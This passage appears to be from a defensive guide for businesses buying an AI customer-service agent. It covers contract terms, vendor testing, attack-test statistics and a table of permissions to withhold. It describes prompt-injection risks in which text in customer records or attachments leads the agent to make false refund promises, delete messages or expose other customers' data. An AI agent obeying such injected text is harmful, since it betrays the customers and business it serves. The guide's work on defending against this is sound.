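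Calder needs to define carefully which incidents Tern must report. Many contracts require notice only of a personal data breach, which would leave out a false refund promise or a deleted message. Calder's definition covers any case in which outside text caused the agent to do something the customer had not authorised. Tern must also report attacks on its other customers, without naming them, because the same attack might work on Calder. Each report is due within three days of Tern confirming the incident.

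The right to test keeps the terms of the permission letter in force for the length of the contract. Calder may test in a trial account twice a year and after each change that Tern must report. Tern may not end the contract or sue over a test that follows the agreed rules, and Calder must give Tern 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public.

The contract should also assign duties among the companies involved. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers, tool providers, hosts of outside services and users. Without clear terms, each company may expect another to act. Here, Tern has to filter the text of customer records, while Calder has to authenticate senders and keep the search limit on.

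### What Calder still cannot check

Calder can judge the skill of AIUC's testers only from the test conditions in the report. It also can't find out whether Tern tuned its filter to attacks that AIUC had used before. Tern's engineers could change the prompt without telling anyone, and on a hosted service Calder probably wouldn't notice. Under the incident clause, Tern can likewise report only the attacks that it or its customers detect.

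The trial may differ from normal use. The 200 fictitious records are shorter and tidier than real ones, and real customers write in ways the employees didn't imitate. A determined attacker could spend weeks on the agent, while Calder spent one day on adaptive attacks.

### What a small buyer can do cheaply

A company without an IT department can still do much of this in a day. It can confirm the certificate with the issuer, check that the product name on it matches the quotation, and read the change log for changes made since the last test. It can then email the vendor to ask for the date of the latest retest and the version tested, the results for each channel the agent reads, and a list of open failures. A vendor with good records should be able to answer quickly.

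Even a short test is worthwhile if the vendor permits it, because it can expose a weak product, though it is much less useful for confirming a strong one. If the true attack success rate is 5 per cent, 30 varied attacks have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and 60 have a 95 per cent chance. If all 30 attacks fail, the buyer can claim only that the success rate is below about 10 per cent.

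Withholding a permission usually takes less work than testing whether it is safe. It can also remove one of the three parts of the "lethal trifecta", all of which Calder's agent would otherwise have. For high-impact actions the agent can still take, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that it ask a person first, however confident it is. The table shows which permissions to withhold when particular evidence is missing.

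| Missing evidence | Permission to withhold | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Results for instructions in customer records | Reading free-text notes; allow only fixed fields such as order status | Answers that depend on a customer's history |
| Results for attachments | Opening attachments from outside | Automatic handling of forms and invoices |
| A test of automatic sending | Sending; let the agent write drafts only | Replies outside working hours |
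| Proof that software limits each search | Searching records at all | Most personalised answers |
| A test of long conversations | Replying more than once without a person | Some of the time saved on difficult customers |
| A retest since the latest model change | Any action that staff can't undo | Automatic refunds and deletions |

Human approval works only if the person can see what they are approving. The Hacker News noted that one browser agent asks permission to click on a page element without identifying the element or giving a reason. Calder's staff will see the full text of each draft, the recipient and the name of every record the agent opened, so they should notice another customer's address, though they might miss a false statement about stock.

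Calder signs the contract with the agent's search limit on, attachments off and free-text notes hidden. The agent may send order-status replies by itself, using a fixed template, but a person must approve everything else. Calder will let the agent read the notes once Tern has extended its filter to them and 300 varied attacks through that channel have failed.
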